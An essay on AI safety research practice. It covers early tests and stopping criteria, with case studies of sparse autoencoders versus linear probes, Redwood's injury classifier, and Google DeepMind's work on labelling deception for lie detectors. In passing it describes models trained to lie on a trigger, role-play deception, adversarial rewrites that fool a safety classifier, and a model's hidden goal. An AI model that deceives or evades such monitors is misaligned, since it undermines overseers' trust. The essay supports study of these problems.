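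Teller's laboratory, X, has also used preset criteria to decide when to stop. Its Foghorn project tried to make fuel from seawater. The main doubt was whether the fuel could be cheap enough, so the team set a target price early, and X ended the project when the team couldn't see how to reach that price within a reasonable time. A price makes a good criterion because it leaves little room to argue about whether the fuel has met it. Safety teams rarely have a criterion this clear, which is another reason for them to agree on a number in advance.

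### Time limits

A team that is still exploring has no specific assumption to test, so no test result can show that it should stop. It can set a deadline instead. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction looks promising, and drops it if not. Meanwhile, the researchers may follow their curiosity, but every few days they ask what the main idea is and whether they have been sidetracked.

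When the time limit is up, the researchers look for a proxy task on which their insight makes a measurable difference. They may choose the task after seeing their findings. For example, students supervised by the team noticed a pattern of internal activity that seemed to mark whether a model knew anything about a person or place. They validated it by strengthening or weakening the pattern, which made the model invent facts or refuse to answer simple questions. If the researchers can't find such a task, Google DeepMind advises them to move on. Those who want to continue anyway may set only one more time limit, and it helps to discuss the decision with somebody outside the project.

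For people new to interpretability, Nanda recommends sprints of one to two weeks, with an hour or two of review after each. He recommends switching projects by default after a sprint and continuing only if it went really well, whereas projects usually continue until someone makes a case against them. Within a sprint, he suggests trying a different approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering a change of direction after two days.

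A two-week limit is a judgment about how long experiments take, and nobody seems to have compared it with other limits. For a LASR Labs team with about eight weeks for experiments, two weeks of exploration would take a quarter of that time, and a two-week extension would bring it to half. That team may want a one-week limit, but a team whose training runs take three days each would learn very little in a week.

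Some researchers do well with looser limits. Google DeepMind describes a project in which Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal before finding a pattern of activity associated with the model's "assistant" character. The group could then test whether strengthening that pattern made the model harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before then. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has excellent judgment and is often among the first to study a new model, when there is plenty to find. It doubts that many of its readers are in the same position.

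### A one-page plan

The detector team can fit its tests and stopping criteria on one page. At the top, it writes the claim it hopes to make, which is that a detector that reads a model's internal activity catches lies that a second model misses when it reads only the transcript. Below that, it names a researcher from another team to make each decision and sets a final date 15 working days away, with at most one five-day extension. The rest of the page is a table.

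| Assumption | Test | Cost | Threshold | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels are valid | Two people separately reread 60 random transcripts marked deceptive | 2 days | At least 54 contain a lie | Keep the dataset | Use hand-checked transcripts for the other tests, and relabel the rest only if both pass |
| The detector catches kinds of lie it wasn't trained on | Train a rough detector with a throwaway script and try it on 50 lies of a new kind and 50 honest answers | 5 days | It flags at least 25 lies and at most 5 honest answers | Go on to the baseline | Stop, and write a short note on which lies it missed |
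| The detector beats the baseline | Compare it with the second model on 50 lies and 50 honest answers, allowing each 5 false alarms | 5 days | It catches at least 5 more lies | Repeat on 100 new transcripts, and build the pipeline if it passes again | Stop, and share the comparison |

The tests follow the order that the ratio rule gave for the team's estimates, and the 30-day pipeline comes only after all three have passed. If the labels are bad, the project changes course but doesn't end.

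The thresholds are partly arbitrary, but the team can check how often luck alone would satisfy them. Suppose the detector and the second model are equally good, and that exactly one of them catches each of 15 lies. The detector would catch at least ten of those 15, and so lead by at least five, about 15% of the time. That risk is high for a test meant to justify 30 days of building. Requiring the same lead again on new transcripts, with about as many disagreements, reduces the chance of passing by luck to roughly 2%.

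## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind: the decisive comparison came late

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2025 the team published a test comparing SAEs with a much simpler tool on a practical task, and the SAEs did worse. The team then cut back its work on SAEs, and in December 2025 it published an account of what it should have done differently.

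### What the two tools do

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A single number is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers suspect that a model represents more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across the whole list.

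An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction that the SAE has learned, the z in front of it is a number that measures how strongly the direction is present, and b is a constant. Researchers call each direction a feature, and say that it is active when its z is above zero. The standard training method minimises

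‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so that most of them stay at zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that turn 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 are active at a time.

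If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works as intended, each feature stands for something a person can name. One might be active on question marks and another on mentions of living rooms. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand which concepts to look for, but they also have no list of the model's true concepts, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them.

A linear probe detects a concept that researchers have chosen in advance. To detect harmful requests, for example, they collect requests labelled harmful or harmless and record the model's activations x on each one. They use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find weights w and a bias b that make the score w·x + b high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. A probe needs labels and finds only the concept it was trained on, but it takes very little work to train.

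The team took up SAEs because they might make any activation readable, which would simplify much other interpretability work. The work depended on the assumption that SAE features would be useful for something that simpler methods could not do, and a linear probe was the obvious baseline for testing this.

### A year of better scores

In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used an SAE to find interpretable features in a small language model. Interest in the technique surged. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight SAE designs published between that month and December 2024. Nanda co-wrote the papers on at least four of them.

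Researchers mostly compared these designs by how well they reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. This was easy to measure and improve, and it gave the team a number to work on, but nobody knew how to convert it into usefulness. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was never realistic, and Google DeepMind now asks what a lower but nonzero error means and how low it would have to be. In his talk on the team's change of direction, Nanda called these measures "pretty mediocre metrics".

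Researchers learned that SAEs still worked on frontier models, and in August 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for Google's openly available Gemma 2 models. But neither result decisively tested the main assumption, because an SAE could work at scale and reconstruct activations well without being useful.

### The test on harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the team's own test in 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, SAEs should already make something possible. They wanted a task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about, and that might favour SAEs. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data.

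They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can draw on every activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as a difference in punctuation between harmful and harmless prompts. A probe with only a few features should be less able to learn such patterns.

Smith and colleagues used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the unfamiliar set. To make the task harder, they disguised some of the harmful requests and put alarming text inside some harmless ones. The unfamiliar prompts came from other sources and used other disguises. The probes read one layer of a Gemma 2 chat model with nine billion parameters. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

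The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe that used only the best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected it to beat the linear probe.

The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations with the chat model, so they might have missed features that matter in chat. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on conversations did about as well.

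The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Performance fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. The SAEs were discarding information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts. That explains part of the SAEs' failure, although the probes limited to a few features may have had other problems.

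The SAEs did help with the data. In an early version of the test, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe as well, so its score slightly overstates how well it would have done without the SAEs. The researchers doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, though they say reading the prompts by hand might have been enough.

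### The same question on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, ran a broader comparison at about the same time. It began as a two-week research sprint, and the first results, on about 60 datasets, looked promising for SAEs. The full study used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page.

For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who picks whichever of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, does best on validation data, then scores it on separate test data. They repeated the exercise with SAE probes added to the list. The difference between the two test scores is what the researcher gains from having SAEs available. This tests the assumption better than a direct comparison would, because a method that usually scores lower can still be useful if people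 can tell when to use it.

With plenty of balanced data, the imaginary researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelled up to half of the examples, and changed the style or language of the test prompts. Validation data would have been misleading in the tests with wrong labels and changed prompts, so there they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAEs gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

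A feature's description can suggest that it detects more than it does. One SAE feature that seemed to represent the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase in English. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, it scored 0.64. The feature responded to the English words but not the French ones.

Several results had favoured SAEs at first. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe how these gains disappeared when they tried harder to find a good baseline:

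- SAE probes seemed to win on some datasets with many wrong labels. But the researchers had chosen the best probe by its test score, which rewards luck. When they chose by validation score, they could not reliably pick the winner.
- SAE probes that read a whole prompt beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that read only its last token (a word or part of a word). But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. When the researchers built one that could also use the whole prompt, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%.
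- SAE features revealed faults in the data, including ungrammatical sentences labelled as grammatical. At Nanda's suggestion, the researchers checked which pieces of ordinary text a logistic regression probe scored highest, and found that simple probes could expose such faults too. Finding them with SAEs was still easier, partly because websites for browsing the features already existed.

Kantamneni and Engels add that they "really wanted SAEs to win". That makes their conclusion more believable, because they had a reason to stop looking for better baselines while the SAEs were ahead.

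### Scores that partly random SAEs can match

Korznikov and colleagues later tested whether a high score shows that an SAE has learned the model's real concepts. If it does, an SAE that can't learn properly should score much lower. They trained some SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points, and compared them with normal ones. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit what the model said about a fact.

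Each direction in these SAEs could still turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room to learn a good deal. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and the reconstruction score of one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The probing score fell much less, and at one setting it equalled that of a normal SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts. This doesn't change the results of the earlier tests, in which SAEs did worse than ordinary probes.

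Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, so, unlike with a real model, they knew which directions an SAE should find. In the more realistic version, four SAE designs explained 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Researchers had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction, but in this experiment a respectable reconstruction score was weak evidence that an SAE had found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the technique.

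### Could the team have tested earlier?

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster using proxy tasks instead of reconstruction scores. The team had wanted to know whether SAEs could make activations readable, and felt it had learned little either way in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Nanda says much the same of the first half of 2024. He says things improved when the team stopped asking whether it was on track for a complete, readable breakdown of a model and started asking what it could do with the technique.

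The comparison needed a model, some labelled text, a linear probe and an SAE. Linear probes were already a standard tool, and Nanda had co-written a 2023 paper that trained them on small sets of individual neurons, which is close to what the team later did with SAE features. The team only had to build the SAE, and one would have been enough for a first test. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on a single GPU, using a model with two billion parameters. The team would have had to do more work in early 2024 because the software and models were older, but not a year's worth.

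The small models in the first SAE papers may have been too simple to represent harmful intent. The team could have started with an easier concept, such as the topic or language of a text, and moved on to harmful intent once it had an SAE for a chat model. Other groups were already trying practical tasks. By about April 2024, Sam Marks and his co-authors had used SAE features to remove a gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's professions. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers tested SAE probes and ordinary probes on detecting misuse of biology, and reported that the SAE probes did slightly better on the one dataset they used. Nanda's team had everything it needed to run its own comparison after Gemma Scope was released in August.

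An early failure might not have convinced anyone, because the team could reasonably have blamed the SAEs of the time and expected better ones to succeed. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared all eight designs as probes, the newer ones were only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. A test with the 2023 design would therefore probably have given a similar result. Nobody could have known that in early 2024, but by repeating the test on each new design, the team could have seen within months that better reconstruction wasn't producing better probes. Smith and colleagues also point out that even a failed test gives researchers a way to measure later progress.

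A test could have saved much more time than it took. Suppose the whole team had spent a month at the start of 2024 running the comparison. If a bad result would have saved the other eleven months of work, the test was worth running as long as the chance of a bad result was above one in eleven. That assumes the year's work had no value, which is too harsh because Gemma Scope made the later tests much easier. If a bad result would have saved only a quarter of those eleven months, the chance would have had to be above 36%. A month of the whole team's time is also a high estimate, since Kantamneni and Engels began to answer the question in a two-week sprint.

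### Whether probing was a fair test

Some researchers think no one should have expected SAEs to win this comparison. In the discussion of the results, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work much better on unfamiliar data, and that there had been no strong reason to think interpretability would help with this task. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues called the linear probe in some sense the optimal tool for the job. With clean labelled data, training a linear probe searches directly for the best direction, while an SAE probe can use only the information that survives the reconstruction.

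A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gives more detailed reasons why even a perfect SAE could do worse than an ordinary probe. The model may not represent the chosen concept as a direction, or may build it out of many features when the SAE probe can use only a few. It may also represent the concept clearly at a different layer from the one that Kantamneni and colleagues used for every dataset. An ordinary probe is affected less in each case because it can combine many weak signals. A reply concedes that testing several layers would have been fairer, but doubts it would have changed the results much.

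Smith and colleagues partly agree. After seeing the results, they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Their SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. It's also possible that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case better training might not help. The test can't distinguish these explanations, so it was better at showing whether SAEs were useful for this task than what was wrong with them.

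Usefulness was the more important question for deciding where to spend the team's time. Monitoring a model requires detecting things like harmful intent. An SAE that doesn't isolate the concepts people care about has a serious limitation, even if it faithfully describes the model's own concepts. The objection is stronger against the conclusion, drawn from these results, that SAE features are not real.

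Marks would rather test interpretability where nobody can collect labels that isolate the concept. For example, it may be hard to find data that separates a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes, because the two usually agree. His work on gender bias was such a test, since his method removed the bias without data labelled by gender. However, a simple technique that deletes certain words later performed well on the same task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still believes the general approach could work where almost nothing else would.

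The harmful-intent test was one of several reasons the team gave up its focus on SAEs. Smith and colleagues call the result "disheartening but not enough to pivot" by itself, because SAEs might happen to be poorly suited to any single task. They also considered the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, and other researchers' failures to beat simple methods when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. The few clear successes mostly involved niche or contrived tasks. The team argues that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find convincing cases where they beat the baselines.

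That is a sensible way to combine weak evidence, but the two probing studies overlap. Both relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. A flaw in those SAEs could have spoiled both results. Kantamneni and colleagues reduce this worry by repeating their main experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. The failures at removing knowledge and steering are also especially useful evidence, because those experiments used SAEs for something other than classifying text.

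### Finding what nobody was looking for

In *Position*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the successes with the failures. They distinguish probing tasks, where the researcher already knows the concept and wants the tool to act on it, from discovery tasks, where the tool has to suggest a concept the researcher doesn't know. They argue that the negative results all concern known concepts and should not discourage anyone from using SAEs to discover unknown ones. For instance, an auditor might use an SAE to look for an unsuspected trait that biases a model's decisions, and a medical researcher might use one to look for unexpected predictors of illness.

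This matches the team's experience. Nobody had trained the SAE to detect question marks, and SAE features also led to the discovery that models represent whether they know anything about a person or place. Nanda now describes SAEs as "actually pretty great" for coming up with explanations he didn't expect, but says they do worse than simple methods when he already knows which concept he wants. His team reduced its work on SAEs because their benefits didn't seem to justify so much of the field's effort, but it still uses them.

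The usefulness of SAEs for discovery also has to be compared with a baseline, because researchers can find unexpected things by reading transcripts, searching the data or asking another language model for explanations. When Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to look for faults in their datasets, simple probes found the faults too. In another success for SAEs, researchers uncovered a model's hidden goal. But they had access to the training documents, some of which were obviously suspicious, and Google DeepMind notes that some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search of those documents.

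Kantamneni and Engels suggest that SAEs might outperform other methods in a test where people have to do a lot of interpretability work quickly. A team could plant faults in 20 datasets and give two groups of researchers a day to find them, with only one group allowed to use SAEs. If that group found no more faults than the other, there would be little reason to train new SAEs for that purpose. The test would take a few days to prepare and could use existing SAEs.

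## Other safety projects that tested late, and some that tested early

Like Nanda's team, other AI safety groups have run a decisive test late and then explained what went wrong. They don't always name the failed assumption or the test that would have exposed it, so readers sometimes have to infer one or both.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, had ten staff in October 2021. Its first adversarial training project aimed to build a system that, as far as the team could tell, never wrote a sentence in which somebody got hurt. Injuries were an arbitrary stand-in for disasters, which people can recognise but can't easily define in code. Redwood thought that, if the project had worked, it would have been the first to show a deep learning system avoiding such a failure with extremely high reliability.

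*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. A language model trained on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A classifier then estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury or made one worse. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another.

To improve the classifier, the team used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training the model on them. Contractors first wrote 1,492 training passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these into another 12,514. Redwood then built an editing tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. Contractors used it to rewrite another 4,904 passages for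 training. Including ordinary passages and test sets, the project used more than 390,000 labelled passages.

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences contained an injury. The team set a threshold strict enough to reject a third of all sentences, which hardly affected the quality of the stories. At that threshold, even the baseline classifier, which had never seen an adversarial example, reduced the rate to about 0.003%, a figure based on only two failures. The final classifier's rate was about 0.002%. If adversarial training had halved the failure rate, the team would have expected one failure instead of two. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so ordinary stories couldn't show whether the training helped.

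The training did help against deliberate attacks. Contractors using the editing tool found failures about half as often in the adversarially trained classifiers as in the baseline, but the trained classifiers were still far from never failing.

After publishing the paper, the team ran two more checks. The first tested whether the classifier had learned from the rewritten passages. At a 50% threshold, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the held-out rewrites harmless, although contractors had labelled most passages of this kind injurious. In the second, a researcher spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the story a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

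Redwood also corrected its claims about the tool. Ziegler and colleagues had reported, based on an informal experiment, that it made contractors ten times as fast at finding failures. A proper comparison found that contractors with the tool were only twice as fast as those without it, at least for the mild failures they usually produced.

In its retrospective, Redwood Research says that it fell well short of its target and that its original announcement was too positive. It would make three main changes:

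- It would train on the worst failures. Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so most of their examples were borderline, such as a remark hinting that someone had cut a throat the day before.
- It would retrain the classifier much more often. The team did so only once while contractors were using the final version of the tool, and many of them found a simple trick and kept repeating it.
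- It would choose a task in which only a capable model could cause the harm. The injury classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, so a bigger model would probably have scored better without teaching the team much about alignment.

Redwood doesn't say which assumption it should have tested first. The project seems to have depended most on the classifier learning something general about injuries from the adversarial examples. Redwood suspects that much of the apparent improvement came instead from the classifier recognising signs of the particular attacks it had trained on.

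The team could have checked this after the first few hundred rewrites by retraining the classifier on most of them and testing it on the rest. This is also an inference, though Redwood ran nearly the same check later. When choosing between classifiers, the team measured how many injuries each one missed, but at strict thresholds, where even a low estimated chance of injury was enough to reject a sentence. A check at a 50% threshold would have shown whether the classifier recognised the injuries. A bad result would have been a reason to try a bigger model before paying for more rewrites. It needn't have ended the project, because Redwood thinks its models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

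Third, the team could have examined the project's relevance before hiring anyone, by asking what it would learn about alignment if a bigger model solved the problem. This question takes an hour to discuss, but it is easier to think of once the project has failed.

Redwood doesn't regard the project as a good negative result either, because its own choices may explain the failure. It moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised on that work, says the team dropped it after several months of disappointing progress and should have been able to decide that in one or two. The team also lost a few weeks to a problem equivalent to one already known in the literature. He also thinks the original project combined two ambitious goals, robustness to any attack and a kind of failure that only people could judge, when Redwood mainly cared about the first. Starting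 with the simplest task would have let the team study that goal without hundreds of thousands of human labels.

### A library and a platform

Erik Jenner, a safety researcher, published a list of research mistakes he made over two years. He worked on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for signs that a model is producing its answer through an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks normal. He wanted to do this using abstractions, or simplified descriptions, of the model's computation.

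Jenner says he wasted a lot of time on this idea and should have been more worried when he couldn't beat simple baselines. He counts ablations, versions of a method with some part removed, as baselines too. If his detector had worked equally well without the abstractions, he would have known they weren't contributing anything.

So Jenner had at least some of the evidence he needed but gave it too little weight. Several researchers he respected had also told him not to get too attached to the idea. He knew in theory that people make this mistake, but most of the earlier ideas that had excited him as much, and that he had spent serious time on, had more or less worked. This suggests that a stopping criterion would have helped him more than another test. He could have agreed with one of those researchers to drop the idea if it didn't beat a specific baseline by a set date.

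Jenner also spent too long writing a software library for anomaly detection, partly because he wanted other people to join the field. He doesn't say how many hours it took, but he says the library also made him keener on experiments that were easy to run with it and reluctant to try any that didn't fit. When he came across a new method, he was tempted to add it to the library before trying a rough version.

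The ratio rule considers only how many days infrastructure takes to build, but a team that has already built some may also judge later tests by how well they fit that infrastructure. Jenner now recommends starting in a rough notebook and reorganising the code only when the mess becomes unpleasant to work with. He says this advice is for people who tend to over-engineer, and that someone whose code is always a mess may need different advice.

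Coordinal Research built a much larger system, a platform for automating safety research. Its founder worked on it for about 18 months, starting in late 2024. A researcher would describe an experiment, such as repeating a published result with one change, and AI agents would write the code, run it and return a report. The company raised $125,000. The finished code was about 350,000 lines long, and the founder estimates that the total, including discarded code, was closer to a million.

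The most important tests came in early 2026. The founder ran the system on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from METR, and spent about $30,000 on computing. Over a month, the average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, on a scale where 1 matches a reference solution. These are the founder's own figures, with outliers removed. In mid-February, a friend tried the platform and couldn't work out how to use it.

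The founder wishes they had run the RE-Bench experiments six to ten months earlier and left the platform until later. The system did well on RE-Bench, so the founder hadn't built on a false assumption about what the agents could do. But the result came too late to be of much use, because newer models soon matched or beat the scores and the founder was burned out. In April a funder turned down a proposed budget of $1 million, citing a lack of research experience. The founder thinks showing concrete results earlier would have made fundraising easier. That seems plausible, although better scores alone might not have answered the funder's objection.

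The platform also depended on other researchers being able to use it, and the failed demonstration was strong evidence that they couldn't. The founder admits building it for personal use and showing it to almost nobody. This suggests that the quickest test would have been to ask three researchers for an experiment each, run the agents by hand and send back the reports. That would have shown within days whether the researchers found the reports useful, before anyone designed a website.

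Another assumption was that a small outside group could build tools that the big AI companies wouldn't soon offer themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made one of Coordinal's early systems redundant and gained much the same features as another of its tools. No quick experiment could have predicted this. The founder could have avoided building general-purpose tools because of this risk, but in 2024 it was much less clear than it is now how fast the companies would catch up.

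### 453 hours

A participant in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, spent 453 hours on a project over about 10 to 12 months in 2023, or roughly eleven weeks of full-time work. The team got a paper into a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The participant thinks the team should have stopped after its presentation at the end of the camp and published what it had, because the extra months didn't improve the results.

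The participant doesn't name a false assumption, so this looks more like stopping late than testing late. This suggests the team needed a deadline more than an experiment. It could have decided beforehand to publish at the end of the camp unless it could name a result that another month would probably produce.

The participant prefers short projects partly because one later succeeded. They spent a few hours on each of two proposals for a bounty programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and won a bounty after about three weeks of work on one of them. But the participant also describes AI research as a field where a few people receive almost all the rewards, so one short project that did well and one long project that didn't are weak evidence about how long projects should last.

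### Three short projects

Boris the Brave, who took a sabbatical to learn AI safety research, dropped several projects quickly. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (Boris the Brave, 2025) describes three of them. He doesn't say how long each took, but he finished at least three other pieces of work in about the same six months, so none can have taken very long.

In the first project, he tested whether language models multiply by adding logarithms. Earlier research had found that they add numbers by representing them partly as angles, so he adapted its code instead of writing his own. He found a direction in the model's activity that tracked the logarithm of a number, but removing it had no significant effect, so the model probably doesn't use it to multiply. He also found no sign of the angles.

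Afterwards he thought of several reasons why multiplication should work differently. For example, logarithms are hard for this kind of network to compute, and products are often too large for a method that handles each number as a single token. He might have thought of these before running the experiment, but because he had borrowed the code, it may have taken little longer than working out the argument.

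For the second project, he trained small models to memorise random facts and studied how they stored them. Nanda had already told him that the problem was "cursed". He found that the models could store about two bits per parameter, then learned that this was a standard result. He could have found it with an hour of searching the literature, so even here he made one check late.

In the third project, Boris the Brave worked on a new kind of sparse autoencoder that was much easier to train. He reduced its reconstruction error by 10% but stopped because he wasn't convinced that its features were good enough to justify more work. Nanda's team took far longer to reach a similar judgment about sparse autoencoders. Boris the Brave's decision may still have been wrong, since he was busy with other projects and doesn't describe a threshold for good features.

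He invested little in any of the three, so he lost little when they failed. A year of such projects could still be less valuable than one long project that works, and his account gives no way to compare the two.

### Checking the labels before building the detector

The imaginary deception-detector team began by doubting its labels. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined a similar doubt about real research in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). They asked whether researchers have any examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they defined as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

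Some false statements are better explained as reflexes. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, and the model probably isn't trying to convince Alice of anything. To tell a strategy from a reflex, researchers have to change what the other party seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

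Role-play causes another problem. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if it were writing a story, describing the agent's posture and steady gaze. Writers don't deceive their readers by making a character lie, so it is unclear whether this answer should count as deception.

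Smith and colleagues asked models how likely they were to encounter such prompts in real use. All but one of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real developers. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have made the model suspicious, so these guesses don't prove that it was suspicious when it answered the original prompts. But the check only required questioning existing models, so anyone planning to train a detector on MASK could have run it first.

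A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to talk Gemini out of this, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere, though false. With the MASK prompts, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always worked. Two prompts that seem to produce the same kind of lie can therefore need different labels.

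The team had hoped to avoid these problems by training a model to hold a known false belief. But to check that the training had worked, they would have to find out what the model believed, which was the original problem. If they also trained the model to hide the belief, they could no longer check by asking. They found this obstacle largely by thinking the plan through, helped by other researchers, who had found that such training implants some beliefs but not others.

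This test came early for the team, which published its doubts before it had a detector to defend. But other researchers in the field had already built detectors and benchmarks by then, and Chughtai had co-written one of the detector papers.

In an earlier paper, *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) argue that a model's deception may not correspond to any single signal inside it. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. If deception similarly consists of the way many parts work together, even perfect labels might not be enough to build a detector. They suggest first studying simpler abilities that deception requires, such as modelling what the user believes.

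Research has continued despite these doubts. In the discussion of the paper posted by Google DeepMind, a lie-detection researcher agrees that progress is slow for the reasons the paper gives but remains optimistic. They would look for statements the model believes are false, because researchers can measure what a model believes about many facts. They add that their own group got this wrong at first and fixed it after criticism from Google DeepMind. In March 2026, the Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI still made the case for detectors that read a model's internal activity, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*.

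Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless either. They recommend studying agents that take actions, because a model's actions can contradict its statements. So the check's main effect may be to help later researchers collect better examples, which is a good outcome for a study that mostly required careful thought and some prompts.

### Blaming the order of the tests

The four late cases differ in how much of the explanation comes from the people involved.

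| Project | Assumption in doubt | Source of that diagnosis | What could have helped sooner | Source of that suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury classifier | The classifier learns something general from attacks | Inference from Redwood's account | Testing it on held-out rewrites after the first few hundred | Inference, though Redwood did this after the paper |
| Anomaly detection | Abstractions beat simpler methods | Jenner | Simple baselines and ablations | Jenner |
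| Coordinal | Other researchers can use the platform | The founder | Running a few requests by hand | Inference |
| AI Safety Camp | None named | None | A date for publishing | Inference from the participant's regret |

Only Jenner identifies both the doubtful assumption and the test. In the other cases, someone who already believes in early testing could easily read that lesson into the story, and the people involved may do this too. For example, the AI Safety Camp participant recommends the lean startup, so their explanation for the failure may partly come from advice they had read.

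People also choose these stories by their outcome. Suppose 80 out of 100 projects test their riskiest assumption late, and 30% of projects succeed whether they test early or late. Of the 70 failures, 56 tested late. If every failed team writes an account, 80% of the accounts will describe late testing, even though it did no harm in this example. To tell whether late testing does harm, a reader would also need to know how many successful projects tested late, and successful teams have little reason to mention it.

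Hindsight makes the problem worse. In 2023, a group of critics called the failure of Redwood's project wholly unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had worked on similar problems for almost a decade without solving them. Steinhardt replied that one could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that failed. He said people had advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected the projects to fail.

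The critics answered that they did not object to the choice of problem. They thought Redwood needed a new approach and might have found one by reading more or talking to experts. They accepted that reading more beforehand can also make researchers dismiss ideas too easily.

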